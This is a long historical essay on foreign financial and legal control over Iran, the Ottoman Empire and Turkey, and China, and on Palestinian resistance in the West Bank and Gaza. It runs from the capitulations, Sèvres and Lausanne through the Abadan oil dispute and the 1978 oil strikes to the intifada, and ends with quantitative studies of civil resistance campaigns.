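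In October the government ordered Shuster to confiscate the estates of a brother of the deposed shah, who had just tried to regain the throne. Russian consular officials, claiming that a Russian bank had an interest in the property, drove off the treasury police. Shuster sent a larger force and seized the estates. On 29 November Russia gave Iran 48 hours to dismiss him, to promise that it would hire no foreigners without Russian and British consent, and to pay for the Russian troops already on their way. Britain wanted Russia's friendship against Germany and did not oppose the ultimatum.

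Parliament refused the terms. Crowds filled the streets of Tehran and people boycotted Russian goods. Russian troops still moved toward the capital, and on 24 December the Iranian cabinet closed parliament and accepted the terms. Shuster left in January and Mornard replaced him. Russia had little need for what the protesters were withholding. Its exporters could bear a short boycott, and its soldiers got their pay and orders from outside Iran.

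### An agreement nobody would ratify

After the Russian Revolution, Britain had almost no foreign rival in Iran. In August 1919 it signed an agreement with the prime minister, Vosuq al-Dowleh, to supply British advisers for Iran's finances and army, along with a loan of £2 million at 7 percent. Britain had secretly promised him and two colleagues about £131,000. As written, the agreement would have given Britain more control than the Belgians had ever had.

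The constitution required parliament to approve treaties, and no parliament had sat since 1915. Vosuq put off calling one, while opposition grew and the agreement became known as a sale of the country. Soviet troops landed on the Caspian coast in May 1920. Vosuq resigned in June, and his successors said they would not carry out the agreement until a parliament had voted on it, but nobody wanted to organize that vote. In February 1921 Reza Khan, an officer of the Cossack Brigade, led troops into Tehran, and the government that took office after the coup cancelled the agreement.

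British advisers had already arrived, and British troops were still in the country. But the British government wanted an Iranian government that would bear the costs of British influence, and it could not get one without an Iranian politician willing to endorse the agreement in parliament. The troops left in the spring of 1921 because Britain could no longer afford them.

### The end of the capitulations

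Reza Khan crushed regional rebellions, built a national army of about 40,000 men and took the throne in 1925. A new tax on sugar and tea let him start a railway without a foreign loan. In May 1927 his government gave foreign powers a year's notice that their subjects would lose their legal privileges under the capitulations. His justice minister rebuilt the courts, and parliament passed the first part of a civil code just before the deadline. The capitulations ended on 10 May 1928. On the same day Britain signed a treaty that recognized Iran's freedom to set its own tariff, in return for assurances about how Iranian courts would treat British subjects.

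| Episode | Public mobilization | Iran's armed force | Position of the powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1906: loan refused | Strong | Weak | Britain and Russia close to a settlement |
| 1911: Shuster dismissed | Strong | Weak; best unit under Russian officers | Russia invading, Britain acquiescent |
| 1919–21: agreement dropped | Broad opposition | Weak until the coup | Britain and Soviet Russia hostile, Britain withdrawing |
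| 1927–28: capitulations ended | Little, and under state control | National army | None prepared to invade |

Popular mobilization influenced these outcomes slowly and through governments, rather than deciding them directly. Iran lost in 1911 despite the crowds, and it ended the capitulations in 1928 without anyone having to shut a bazaar, after Reza Shah had tamed parliament and the press. Earlier mobilization still mattered because it had made foreign privilege impossible for Iranian politicians to defend openly, and Vosuq's fate was a recent warning.

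The powers had changed more obviously. The Russian state that sent the ultimatum no longer existed, and the Soviet government had renounced Russia's legal privileges in Iran and cancelled Iran's debts to Russia in a treaty of 1921. Britain was short of money and troops after the war, and its former partner in the north was now a rival. It also had little reason to endanger its oil interests in a quarrel over consular courts. The oil company that had grown out of the D'Arcy concession operated under Iranian law, in a province that Reza Shah's army had recently occupied. Americans had a similar commercial reason to avoid a quarrel in China, where they expected a friendly government to buy more.

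It is harder to say how much each of these mattered. Comparing two cases isolates a cause only when they are alike in other respects, and between 1911 and 1928 Iran acquired an army and a new legal code, and neighboring Russia became part of the Soviet Union. The comparison does show that mass mobilization was not enough in 1911 and that a large movement in the streets was not needed in 1928. It does not show whether Reza Shah would have succeeded against the Russia of 1911, or whether Shuster's parliament could have ended the capitulations in 1928 without an army. My guess is that Reza Shah would have failed, but there is no case to check this against.

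China offers somewhat closer comparisons. The Nationalists made much the same claim against much the same British Empire at Canton in 1923 and 1926, but by 1926 they had gained an army and a mass boycott, and Britain's allies would no longer help it. Hankou and Shanghai are a closer pair still, because the same movement faced the same opponent in both cities in the same winter. The difference there seems to lie in how much Britain thought each city was worth.

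Earlier successes also helped later ones. Turkey had won recognition of its legal authority over foreigners in 1923, which gave Iran a precedent. Germany's loss of its privileges in China encouraged the campaign against everyone else's, and each tariff treaty made it more awkward for the next power to refuse. Treating Iran and a dozen Chinese treaties as separate evidence that repudiation works would therefore count one change in world politics many times.

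### Officials under new orders

Few officials in China had to change sides, because the Customs was legally a Chinese department. A clerk in Shanghai could serve under Aglen in January 1927 and under Maze in 1929 in the same job, calculating duties at a higher rate. Only officials near the top had to choose. Maze chose the Nationalists, which spared them from building their own service. Canton's inspection corps suggests that they could probably have built one, but they would have lost revenue and worsened their quarrel with the lenders.

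In an automated customs service, that choice would belong to whoever controlled the software. If that were whichever government held legal authority, a decree could take effect faster than in 1927, with no official in Aglen's position to object. If a company abroad kept control, a government that seized the customs house might gain little more than the building. It would then need its own inspectors and people who still knew how to do the work.

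In Iran, armed men's choice of whether to cooperate mattered most. Iranian police closed parliament in December 1911. Their chief, Yeprem Khan, had fought to restore the constitution two years earlier, but he judged that resistance to Russia was hopeless. The Cossack Brigade kept its Russian officers until 1920 and lost them largely because Britain pushed them out. Four months later the brigade marched on Tehran under an Iranian commander. By 1928 Reza Shah paid the soldiers, and most members of parliament owed him their seats.

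## War as a way out of foreign financial control

The Ottoman government cancelled its capitulations fourteen years before Reza Shah ended Iran's. It chose to do so while the great powers were at war with one another. The Turkish government that followed had to fight to keep the capitulations from being restored, and the powers accepted their end only in 1923.

### Cancelling the treaties in 1914

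On 2 August 1914, as war spread across Europe, the Ottoman government signed a secret alliance with Germany and postponed all debt payments for a month, including payments on foreign loans and to the debt council. According to 1914-1918-online, the postponement stayed in force throughout the war. On 9 September the government told the foreign embassies that the capitulations would end on 1 October. Genell (2026), in *From Law to Force*, describes the parades and speeches that followed across the empire. Ottoman officials had wanted these treaties gone since 1856 and had tried legal reform and negotiation. Genell sees the announcement as a decision to rely on power instead.

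Both European alliances and the United States protested. *The Attempt of Turkey to Abrogate the Capitulations*, a comment in an American law journal that year, suggested that the Ottomans expected each alliance to accept the abrogation in return for Ottoman neutrality. It cited a precedent from the Franco-Prussian War, when Russia threw off a treaty ban on its warships in the Black Sea. The Ottoman government went ahead despite the protests. *The Ambassador in Turkey (Morgenthau) to the Secretary of State* (Morgenthau, 1914), a telegram sent on 1 October, reported that the government had closed the foreign post offices and raised customs duty without incident.

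In 1905, several powers jointly sent warships to seize the customs house on the Ottoman island of Mytilene, and the sultan accepted foreign supervision of Macedonia's finances. In 1914, those powers needed their ships to fight each other, and each side had reason not to push the Ottomans toward the other.

To keep the empire out of the war, the debt council's French and British members tried to stop it from seizing the council's revenues. They thought a government that could not pay its army would not fight. The plan failed when Germany offered the empire 5 million liras in gold in October, and the empire entered the war within weeks.

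In Emerson's terms, the old creditors lost power because the treasury had found another lender. But relief from the old debts brought inflation and new debt. Germany advanced about 180 million liras during the war, only some 9 million of it in gold. The rest was in German treasury bonds, which backed Ottoman paper money. The debt council issued the notes itself because it knew the government was thinking of seizing its revenues and did not want to provoke the government. By October 1918 the price of sugar had risen from 3 piastres to 100, and the empire's total debt had grown from 158 million liras to 289 million.

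Germany accepted the end of the capitulations in 1917, when it needed the Ottoman army. The empire's defeat the next year left Britain, France and Italy to decide whether the capitulations would return.

### What Sèvres would have restored

The sultan's government signed the Treaty of Sèvres on 10 August 1920. Qatar Digital Library's *Treaty of Peace with Turkey* (1920) sets up a Financial Commission with one British, one French and one Italian member, plus a Turkish member who could only advise. The finance minister would have to submit his budget to the commission before parliament saw it, and parliament could change it only with the commission's approval. The government would also need the commission's consent to borrow, even from its own citizens, or to grant a concession, even to a Turkish subject.

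The Treaty of Sèvres let the debt council keep its assigned taxes and put all of Turkey's other resources at the commission's disposal. According to the treaty text published by the Qatar Digital Library, those resources would first pay the commission's salaries and the cost of the Allied occupation, then compensation for Allied civilians. The commission would also appoint and dismiss the head of the customs. Allied countries that had never had capitulations would get them.

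### How Ankara took over the taxes

Allied troops formally occupied Istanbul in March 1920. The following month Mustafa Kemal, an Ottoman general, opened a rival parliament in Ankara, which needed money at once. Navaro says in a self-published essay, *Ottoman Foreign Debt*, that the debt council had been collecting over half of Anatolia's revenue and that Ankara had nobody to replace its staff. Ankara's first finance minister, Hakkı Behiç, therefore called in the council's representative and told him to go on collecting, deduct his expenses and hand over the rest until there was peace.

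About 8,000 debt administration employees kept their jobs, and Ankara's 1920 budget set aside 12.1 percent of spending for the administration, second only to defense. Villagers went on paying the same taxes to the same clerks, but the bondholders lost their income from Anatolia because a government with soldiers had redirected it. Nationalist forces also took cash from Ottoman Bank branches. The bank's minutes from late 1920, which Google Arts & Culture reproduces, list 73,950 liras removed.

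The Ankara government also had to compel its own people. In August 1921, with a Greek army advancing on the city, Mustafa Kemal ordered merchants to give up 40 percent of their stocks of cloth, leather, flour and other supplies in return for a promise to pay later. Special courts sentenced deserters to death. Soviet Russia helped with gold and weapons.

### Why the Allies did not fight on

In November 1918 the British army had nearly four million men, and most of them wanted to go home. In January 1919 some 10,000 soldiers at Folkestone refused to board ships for France, and thousands more protested elsewhere. The new war secretary, Winston Churchill, dropped the discharge scheme they resented and gave priority to men who had served longest. By 1922 the army had fewer than a quarter of a million men, many of them needed elsewhere in the empire. The government was short of money and did not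 want to recruit more.

The Allies relied on Greece for the troops they lacked. Greek forces landed at Smyrna (now İzmir) in May 1919 with Allied approval and later pushed deep into Anatolia. In November 1920, Greeks voted out Eleftherios Venizelos, the prime minister who had sent the troops. King Constantine then returned to the throne. France had distrusted him since the world war, and his return gave France and Italy a reason to stop supporting Greece.

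France had been fighting Ankara's forces in Cilicia, in the south, but signed a separate agreement with Ankara in October 1921 and withdrew. Italy left its zone in the southwest the same year. Navaro notes that both left the nationalists a good deal of military equipment. French investors held more of the Ottoman debt than anyone else, and by then only Ankara could collect the Anatolian taxes that might repay them.

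The Greek advance on Ankara failed in September 1921. *War, Risk, and Gold* finds from gold prices in Istanbul that traders took that year's Turkish victories as a sign that the war could end soon. In August 1922 the Turkish army broke through the Greek lines, and on 9 September it entered Smyrna. It then turned toward the Dardanelles, where a small British force held the town of Chanak (Çanakkale).

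The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, wanted to hold Chanak. On 15 September his government asked the dominions, the self-governing countries of the empire, for troops. New Zealand and Newfoundland agreed quickly, and Australia agreed but was obviously reluctant. Canada answered that its parliament would have to decide, and South Africa promised nothing. France and Italy pulled out the detachments they had stationed beside the British.

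On 29 September the cabinet ordered its local commander, General Charles Harington, to give the Turks an ultimatum. He did not deliver it and went on negotiating, and the two sides agreed to an armistice on 11 October. Andrew Bonar Law, a former Conservative leader, had just written to the newspapers that Britain could not police the world alone. Later that month Conservative members of parliament voted to leave Lloyd George's coalition, partly because of Chanak, and Lloyd George resigned.

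The British government needed almost nothing from the people of Anatolia to hold Chanak, but it did need British taxpayers, Canadian ministers, French battalions and a general willing to deliver an ultimatum, and most of them refused or hesitated. Machines could have replaced some of the soldiers, but not the votes in parliament. This dependence on its own side limited the government far more than any need for Turkish labor.

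### The terms of Lausanne

The peace conference opened at Lausanne in November 1922. Ankara had told its delegates to break off talks rather than accept the capitulations. By Navaro's account, Britain gave up foreigners' tax and trade privileges more easily than their legal ones. The chief Turkish delegate, İsmet (later İnönü), eventually let Britain save face by accepting a few foreign legal advisers, and then kept them away from the reform of Turkish law.

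The treaty, which both sides signed on 24 July 1923, compares with the earlier arrangements as follows.

| | Before August 1914 | Sèvres, 1920 (never ratified) | Lausanne, 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreigners' legal privileges | Capitulations | Restored, and extended to more countries | Abolished |
| Import duty | 11 percent | 11 percent unless the commission changed it | The Ottoman tariff of 1916, for five years |
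| Budget | Ottoman government, apart from assigned taxes | Financial Commission | Turkish government |
| Prewar debt | Owed by the Ottoman Empire | Shared with successor states | Shared with successor states |

Article 28 of the *Treaty of Lausanne* (Milestone Documents, 1923) abolishes the capitulations "in every respect", but a separate agreement limited Turkey's tariffs. The Ottoman government had drawn up the 1916 tariff itself, with duties in paper money that had since lost most of its value. To offset this, the *Commercial Convention* (Turkish Embassy in Rome) multiplied the old duties by a coefficient, such as 12 or 9, that moved with the exchange rate. A 1916 duty of 10 piastres became 120 or 90. Turkey also had to drop its import bans, with exceptions for purposes such as public health, national security and state monopolies.

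The convention ran for five years. According to UK Parliament records, Britain, Italy and Japan ratified it on 6 August 1924, so Turkey regained its freedom to set tariffs in August 1929. *Post-war Economies (Turkey)* (Barlas, 2016) puts the average level of protection under Turkey's new tariff at 46 percent.

The treaty divided the debt's annual payments among Turkey and the other states that now held Ottoman territory, in proportion to the revenue each territory had produced before the Balkan Wars. Barlas puts Turkey's share at two-thirds. The Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs's copy of the treaty gives the countries twenty years to pay their arrears, without interest, and releases Turkey from its wartime debts to Germany and Austria, whose claims the Allies had taken over. In return, Turkey gave up the German and Austrian gold that had backed its first notes and the money it had paid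 for warships that Britain requisitioned in 1914.

### The debt after the war

Turkey's leaders could have tried to repudiate the prewar debt altogether, as Soviet Russia had done with the tsar's debts in 1918. Navaro argues that they never considered this because they wanted trade and credit from the West. Rıza Nur, one of the Lausanne delegates, wrote that an impoverished Turkey could not develop without European capital. Turkey agreed to pay, but by Navaro's account it could not borrow abroad before 1930.

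The Treaty of Lausanne had not settled which currency Turkey would pay in. The French franc had lost most of its prewar value, so paying in gold would have cost Turkey several times as much as paying in francs. Turkey had also refused to let the debt council resume collecting Turkish taxes. A 1928 agreement settled the terms, and Turkey began paying the bondholders from its own budget.

The world slump hit almost immediately. By Barlas's figures, the prices of Turkey's leading export crops (tobacco, raisins, hazelnuts and cotton) halved in the next few years. Turkey stopped paying in full in 1930. A new settlement in 1933 cut the debt to a small fraction of its earlier size and replaced it with bonds paying 7.5 percent. *Lozan Konferansı sonrasında tasfiye edilen Fransız imtiyazları*, a thesis on French concessions in Turkey, traces the remaining debt through further agreements in 1944 and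 1948 and dates its end to spring 1950. Other accounts put the last payment in 1954.

The bondholders made their largest concession ten years after the fighting, when the government paid less than it owed. The war had made this possible by removing the bondholders' tax collectors, and by 1930 no creditor government was willing to send a fleet to replace them.

Turkey did not win everything it fought for. It lost the oil-bearing province of Mosul to British-run Iraq, and it had to keep the Straits demilitarized until 1936. The Treaty of Lausanne returned surviving property in Turkey to its Allied owners, and foreign companies kept running several railways until the state took them over between 1929 and 1937.

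### China's treaties of 1943

China had regained control of its tariffs by 1930, but Britain and the United States still had their own courts there and a share in running Shanghai's International Settlement. They gave up these privileges in two treaties signed on 11 January 1943, while China was their ally against Japan.

Britain and the United States gave up little in practice at the time, because Japan had occupied Shanghai's foreign districts since December 1941. Japan was also competing with them for Chinese support, and on 9 January 1943 it promised the Chinese government it had set up in Nanjing to hand over Japan's concessions in China and end Japan's legal privileges there. Britain and the United States needed China to stay in the war because Chinese armies were holding down large numbers of Japanese troops.

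Britain refused to give up Hong Kong or the adjacent New Territories, which it leased. By then China had been fighting for more than five years, and estimates of its dead by 1945 commonly range from 14 to 20 million.

### The people killed and driven out

Barlas puts the population of what is now Turkey at 16.5 million in 1914. By the end of the war, the Muslim population had fallen by about 2 million, and the Armenian population had fallen from 1.5 million to 100,000. From 1915 the Ottoman government deported Armenians toward the Syrian desert. Soldiers, gendarmes and armed bands massacred them on the way, and hunger and disease killed many others. Most historians call this genocide. Estimates of the dead range from about 600,000 to 1.5 million. Many survivors fled abroad.

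About 1.2 million Greek Orthodox people left Anatolia. Many fled in 1922, when the Turkish army took Smyrna and fire destroyed much of the city. An agreement of January 1923 forced most of those who remained to leave, and forced Muslims out of Greece in exchange. Barlas counts 500,000 Muslims who arrived from Greece and the Balkans. The Greek army had burned towns and killed civilians during its campaign. At Lausanne, Greece accepted that it owed reparations, but Turkey waived them because Greece could not pay.

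The Ottoman government cancelled the capitulations months before the Armenian deportations began, so killing the Armenians did not help to end foreign privileges. But the war that kept the powers from enforcing their treaties also kept them from protecting anyone inside the empire. The Turkish victory later let many perpetrators escape trial. The *Treaty of Sèvres* (1920), as published by the Armenian National Institute, would have required Turkey to hand over those whom the Allies held responsible for the massacres. The Treaty of Lausanne dropped this requirement, and an attached declaration granted an amnesty.

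### Damage and refusal

The Ottomans in 1914 and the Chinese in 1943 gained because they could withhold an alliance, or at least neutrality, that stronger powers wanted. Neither was offering ordinary labor or trade. Britain and the United States valued China for the damage its army could do to Japan, and a country without an army would have had much less to bargain with.

From 1919 to 1922 the Turks used military force to make foreign control harder to enforce. In March 1920, when Ankara had almost no regular army, the Allies were able to occupy Istanbul together. By September 1922 they faced an army that had just beaten the Greeks, and their alliance fell apart within days. The dominions, the French and the Conservatives all had their own reasons for refusing to help Lloyd George, but the Turkish army had made helping him more dangerous.

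Withholding taxes and labor alone would not have been enough. The Financial Commission would have collected little money in the interior of Anatolia, but the Greek army could have stayed, since its men and most of its supplies came from elsewhere. Ankara's seizure of the debt council's revenue mattered mainly because it helped pay for an army.

The Turks also did not have to do much damage to Britain itself. Mohseni's model measures imposed cost as a share of what the dominant party could produce, and by that measure the damage to Britain was tiny. That small amount was enough because the people whose help the British government needed did not think Anatolia was worth another war.

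## Rulers who could do without the people

Emerson's theory predicts that refusing to cooperate will do little against an opponent who can get the same thing elsewhere. Iran's oil makes a good test because it stopped flowing twice within thirty years. Iran's opponent in 1951 was a company that also had oilfields in other countries, while the shah, whom Iranian oil workers opposed in 1978, had no oilfields abroad.

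### The Abadan dispute, 1951–53

In March 1951 Iran's parliament nationalized the Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, which had grown out of the D'Arcy concession and was mostly owned by the British government. Iran seemed to be in a strong position. Time magazine reported that the company produced 700,000 barrels a day in 1950, more than a third of all Middle Eastern oil. The company met a quarter of Britain's oil needs, including fuel for the navy, and ran the world's largest refinery at Abadan, in southwestern Iran.

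Mohammad Mosaddegh, who became prime minister that spring, was willing to go on selling oil to Britain, but only as Iranian property. The company would not accept this. Its tankers stopped loading, the storage tanks filled up, and the refinery closed. In June, Time's *Foreign News* estimated that Western Europe alone would need another 300,000 barrels a day. According to the article, other Middle Eastern fields could pump more crude oil, but nobody could replace Abadan's refining capacity for a long time.

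The company owned half of Kuwait's oil producer and almost a quarter of Iraq's. *Oilfields in Kuwait*, a newspaper report of the company's own figures, shows that Kuwait's output rose from an average of 1.82 million tons a month in the first half of 1951 to 2.72 million in July, while Iran's fell from an average of 2.63 million to 0.47 million. Kuwait therefore made up about two-fifths of the loss in a single month. The company's chairman soon announced that it had replaced two-thirds of its lost oil, according to Time's *Oil & Gas*.

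These are approximate outputs in thousands of barrels a day:

| Country | 1950 | 1952 |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | 660 | 30 |
| Kuwait | 340 | 750 |
| Saudi Arabia | 550 | 820 |
| Iraq | 140 | 390 |

Iran's three neighbors together added about 930,000 barrels a day, while Iran lost about 630,000. Demand for oil was growing, so the neighbors would have pumped more anyway, but oil buyers never ran short enough to make Britain settle. The American government helped by letting its oil companies coordinate their supplies. Refined fuel was a bigger problem, as Time had expected, and Britain had to spend scarce dollars on it while companies expanded refineries elsewhere.

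Iran, meanwhile, could hardly sell any oil. Britain threatened to sue anyone who bought it, and in July 1952 forced a tanker carrying Iranian oil into the port of Aden. Most industrial countries refused to let their technicians work at Abadan, and the Iranian government had to go on paying thousands of idle oil workers. In August 1953 the American and British intelligence services helped organize a coup that removed Mosaddegh.

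Iran did gain from a settlement in 1954, which let it keep legal ownership of the oil and gave it half of the profits. Anglo-Iranian had to share the business with American, Dutch and French companies. But foreign companies again ran the fields. To stop the companies from replacing its oil, Iran would have needed Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and Iraq to hold theirs back too, but their rulers were glad of the extra income. In 1960 the four countries and Venezuela founded OPEC, the oil exporters' organization, and in the 1970s its members were able to raise prices together.

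### The oil strikes of 1978–79

By the 1970s oil supplied roughly three-quarters of the Iranian government's revenue. The industry produced 6.05 million barrels a day before the strikes, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Iranian Oil Crisis*, but it needed few workers. Jafari's *The Imam, the strikers and the black, black oil* puts its share of the country's 3.54 million workers at 2.3 percent, or about 81,000 people, and at 4.5 percent with subcontractors' employees included.

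Mass demonstrations against the shah had been going on since January 1978, but the oil workers' first strikes, in September, were mainly about pay and housing. Jafari (2018), in *Oil, labour and revolution in Iran*, reports that the shah's secret police counted about 11,000 strikers in the second half of that month, while another estimate is 30,000. The strikes became more political after soldiers entered the Abadan refinery in October and arrested workers.

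| Date in 1978 | Barrels a day | Situation |
|---|---|---|
| Before October | 6.05 million | Normal output |
| Around the start of November | About 1.5 million | 37,000 oil workers on strike |
| Early December | About 4 million | Strikes resume after a lull |
| 17 December | 2.2 million | Soldiers forcing people to work |
| 30 December | 250,000 | Foreign staff leaving, thousands of workers gone |

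The figure of 37,000 strikers comes from Time's *A grim week of strikes, slowdowns and lingering discontent*. About 1 percent of Iran's workers had cut the country's oil output by three-quarters. Time put the cost to the government at about $60 million a day. That roughly matches the report in The Harvard Crimson's *Iranians Start Work Stoppage* (1978) that a 15-day strike cost the treasury more than $1 billion.

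The government tried to get the oil flowing again by granting large pay rises. In November the shah appointed a military government, which arrested about 200 strike leaders and evicted workers from company housing. The strikes faded by the end of the month, so repression could work for a while. In December the workers went on strike again, this time demanding that the shah leave.

Replacing them proved much harder. On 26 December the authorities brought in 500 people, most of them retired oil workers, to restart one unit of the Tehran refinery. The unit produced 17,000 barrels a day. A few foreign specialists had kept some of the southern fields going, but on 23 December gunmen killed Paul Grimm, the American who ran the main oil services company, and many of the rest fled. More than 6,000 Iranian workers resigned in protest at the army's threats. The government also arranged to import kerosene,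 but that would only fuel people's stoves and earn nothing.

Even inside the Abadan refinery, no single group could keep production going. The control room operators were the last to join the strike. There were few of them, and Jafari thinks they felt responsible for the whole plant. Some returned to work on 16 December, but their unit stood idle because it needed repairs and the maintenance workers were on strike. The office staff who ran the payroll computers also refused to calculate wages for strikebreakers alone. Management gave in and paid everyone, so the company was helping to support the strike.

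By early January 1979, Iran needed about 960,000 barrels of oil a day for its own use, nearly four times what it was producing. Ministries and the army ran short of fuel. NZPA-Reuter's *Iran paralysed as people unite to force Shah out* quoted diplomats who thought the oil strike had left the shah little choice but to make a political move. He left Iran on 16 January, and the monarchy fell on 11 February.

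Jafari gives the oil strikes a larger part in the shah's fall than most historians do. By December, civil servants, teachers, bank staff and airline workers had also walked out, huge crowds filled the streets, and the shah kept switching between concessions and force. Soldiers deserted, and some joined the final uprising. The oil workers were one of several groups that helped bring him down, but no other group could have cut off so much of his income so quickly.

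They soon lost control of the strike. At the end of December Ayatollah Khomeini, the revolution's exiled leader, set up a committee to restart production for domestic use, and his allies used it to take over coordination from the workers' committees. The workers had no national organization strong enough to resist. The new government imposed its own managers on the industry and within a few years suppressed the oil workers' elected councils. Something similar had happened to Canton's strikers in 1926, when a friendly government made terms without them.

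Buyers replaced much of Iran's oil in 1979, about as easily as they had under Mosaddegh in 1951. This did not help the shah, because the money went to Saudi Arabia and other producers, and he could not replace the people who produced Iran's oil.

### The Palestinian uprising of 1987

Israel had occupied the West Bank and Gaza since 1967. By the 1980s nearly 90 percent of the goods imported into these territories came from Israel, and about 110,000 Palestinians from the territories worked in Israel. They made up more than a third of the territories' workers but only about 7 percent of Israel's workforce, though their share of construction workers was much larger. Each side needed the other, but the Palestinians needed Israeli wages more than Israel needed their labor.

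The first intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in December 1987. Its underground leaders called for strikes, boycotts and tax refusal. Hundreds of Palestinian police officers and tax collectors resigned, and Israeli soldiers took over some of their work. Many Palestinians stayed away from jobs in Israel on strike days, but most could not afford to give those jobs up.

A boycott of goods was easier to sustain where a Palestinian company made the same thing. MERIP, an American magazine on the Middle East, reported that Dubek, an Israeli cigarette maker, said its sales in the territories had fallen by 80 percent in the first eight months of 1988. Incomes there had fallen by an estimated 25 percent, so some smokers may have cut down to save money, but that can hardly explain the whole drop. The boycott hurt Dubek much more than it hurt the Israeli government, which did not depend on cigarette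 sales in the territories.

### Beit Sahour refuses its taxes

In the summer of 1989, Beit Sahour, a town next to Bethlehem, decided to withhold its taxes. It had about 15,000 people, most of them Christians, and 320 businesses, according to *Conscience and History* by NWTRCC, an American network of war-tax resisters. Residents told JTA, a Jewish news agency, that they paid more in taxes than they got back in services (*IDF Bent on Ending Tax Strike*). They also opposed the occupation itself.

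The army sealed off the town for five or six weeks. Soldiers escorted tax collectors from door to door, and the Los Angeles Times (1989) reported that they took furniture, televisions, pianos and anything else of value. *Marching with Beit Sahour*, an article in an activist magazine, puts the property seized at over $3 million and the number of arrests at close to 350. If the property figure is right, the average business lost more than $9,000, and the total was about a thousandth of Israel's annual aid from the United States.

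Both sides claimed to have won. When the army left, it announced that everyone who owed taxes had paid, lost property or gone to jail. JTA's *IDF Lifts Siege on Beit Sahur Saying It Quashed Tax Revolt* found no sign that the residents had given up voluntarily. MERIP's *Religion and Political Identity in Bayt Sahour* (1990) calls the tax strike successful. The residents had shown that they would not pay willingly, but the army could collect without their help. Unlike the Ottoman tobacco guards, it did not need a village headman to be present at its searches.

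The refusal might still have worked if it had spread, because the army could not have searched every house in the West Bank for six weeks. Palestinians elsewhere held a five-day strike in support, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tax Revolt Galvanizes Struggle*, but they did not manage similar tax revolts. Other towns had good reason to hesitate after seeing what happened to Beit Sahour's shopkeepers.

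The town had more success reaching people abroad. Reports of soldiers carrying off sofas embarrassed Israel, and the LA Times reported that its officials were on the defensive for the first time in months. Galtung had argued that year that people in this position need intermediaries closer to their opponents. The American government was the obvious candidate, but in November it vetoed a United Nations resolution calling on Israel to return the property.

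### Replacing Palestinian workers

In March 1993, after a series of attacks on Israelis, Israel closed the territories and let Palestinians in only with permits that it could cancel at any time. Builders and farmers complained that they had nobody to do the work. The government let them recruit abroad, mainly in Romania for construction and in Thailand for farming.

In the 1990s, Israel replaced much of its Palestinian labor with workers from other countries in about three years. The number of Palestinians working in Israel fell from about 115,000 in 1992 to around 60,000 in the middle of the decade, while permits for workers from other countries rose from under 10,000 to around 100,000.

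Strikes during the uprising had already made employers worry about relying on Palestinians, but the government acted mostly because of the attacks. The replacement was also incomplete. Many employers preferred Palestinians because they knew the work, spoke some Hebrew and went home at night, and by 2000 more than 100,000 were working in Israel again. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, Israel suspended most permits, and more than 150,000 Palestinians lost access to jobs in Israel and its settlements. Work stopped at many building sites. Israel recruited tens of thousands of workers from India, Sri Lanka and elsewhere, but a year later it still had too few.

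Israeli builders would therefore have paid a lot to keep their Palestinian workers. But this gave the workers little influence over the government, which was willing to let the builders lose money. A refusal to cooperate may do the most harm to people who don't make the decisions.

### Colonizers who wanted land

The Australian historian Patrick Wolfe distinguished colonies by what the colonizers wanted. In *Settler Colonialism and the Elimination of the Native* (2006), he argued that settlers in places such as Australia and North America mainly wanted land. A settler who wanted a valley for his own farm was better off if the people living there left or died. British officials in India, by contrast, lived off the work and taxes of Indians and would have been ruined without them.

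Wolfe thought this difference explained how Americans defined race. Slave owners profited from having more slaves, so the law made the child of an enslaved woman a slave, whoever the father was, and later rules counted anyone with a Black ancestor as Black. Native Americans held land that settlers wanted, so officials often required a minimum share of Native ancestry before recognizing someone as Native, which reduced the number of people with a claim to the land.

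In practice, many settlers also wanted labor. Aboriginal stockmen did much of the work on northern Australia's cattle stations for little or no pay. In 1966 about 200 Gurindji workers and their families walked off the Wave Hill station, at first over wages and conditions and later over land. They regained part of their land in 1975 with help from unions and supporters in the cities. But in March 1966, a few months before the walk-off, an industrial tribunal had ruled that Aboriginal stockmen should get equal pay. Around the time the ruling took effect, in December 1968, many stations dismissed their Aboriginal workers and turned to helicopters, trucks and smaller crews. Historians disagree about how much of this the ruling caused.

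Wolfe also applied his argument to Israel, citing the Zionist campaign, decades before the state existed, to have Jewish employers hire only Jews. Many people reject the comparison, since Jews came to Palestine as refugees or because they considered it their ancestral homeland. The distinction between wanting land and wanting labor is useful even if they are right. A strike by Palestinian builders could delay an apartment block in Tel Aviv, but it gave Israel no reason to leave the West Bank.

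### Counting campaigns

Case histories can easily be unrepresentative, so political scientists have also studied large numbers of campaigns. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Each had at least 1,000 participants and sought to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or secede. They counted a campaign as a success if it achieved its full aim within a year of its peak and had visibly contributed to the result.

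By this measure, 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is largely because nonviolent campaigns attract more people. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, four times as many as the average violent one. Large and varied crowds are also more likely to include soldiers' relatives and neighbors, and the soldiers may then refuse to shoot.

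The advantage came mostly from campaigns against a country's own government and was slight in campaigns against foreign occupation. Emerson would have expected roughly this, since an occupier usually draws its soldiers and taxes from its own country. But there were too few nonviolent campaigns against occupiers to rely on the difference. None of the few nonviolent campaigns for secession succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did.

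Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, reports that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 percent in the 1990s, but that fewer than 34 percent of those since 2010 had succeeded. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8 percent. Recent nonviolent campaigns have been smaller, averaging 1.3 percent of the population at their peak, compared with 2.7 percent in the 1990s. Chenoweth also thinks that organizers rely too much on street demonstrations, which are quicker to arrange over social media than strikes but put less pressure on a government. Governments have also learned from one another, and the ones most vulnerable to protest may already have fallen.

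### Disputes over the coding

Chenoweth and Stephan count the Iranian revolution as a nonviolent success and the first intifada as a nonviolent partial success. Most participants in both were unarmed, but in Iran gunmen killed oil managers and guerrillas fought in the revolution's last days, and Palestinian youths threw stones and petrol bombs. Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, objected that their data left out many campaigns and counted others as nonviolent despite riots. When he added cases and separated out campaigns with unarmed violence, strictly nonviolent campaigns no longer did better than those with riots.

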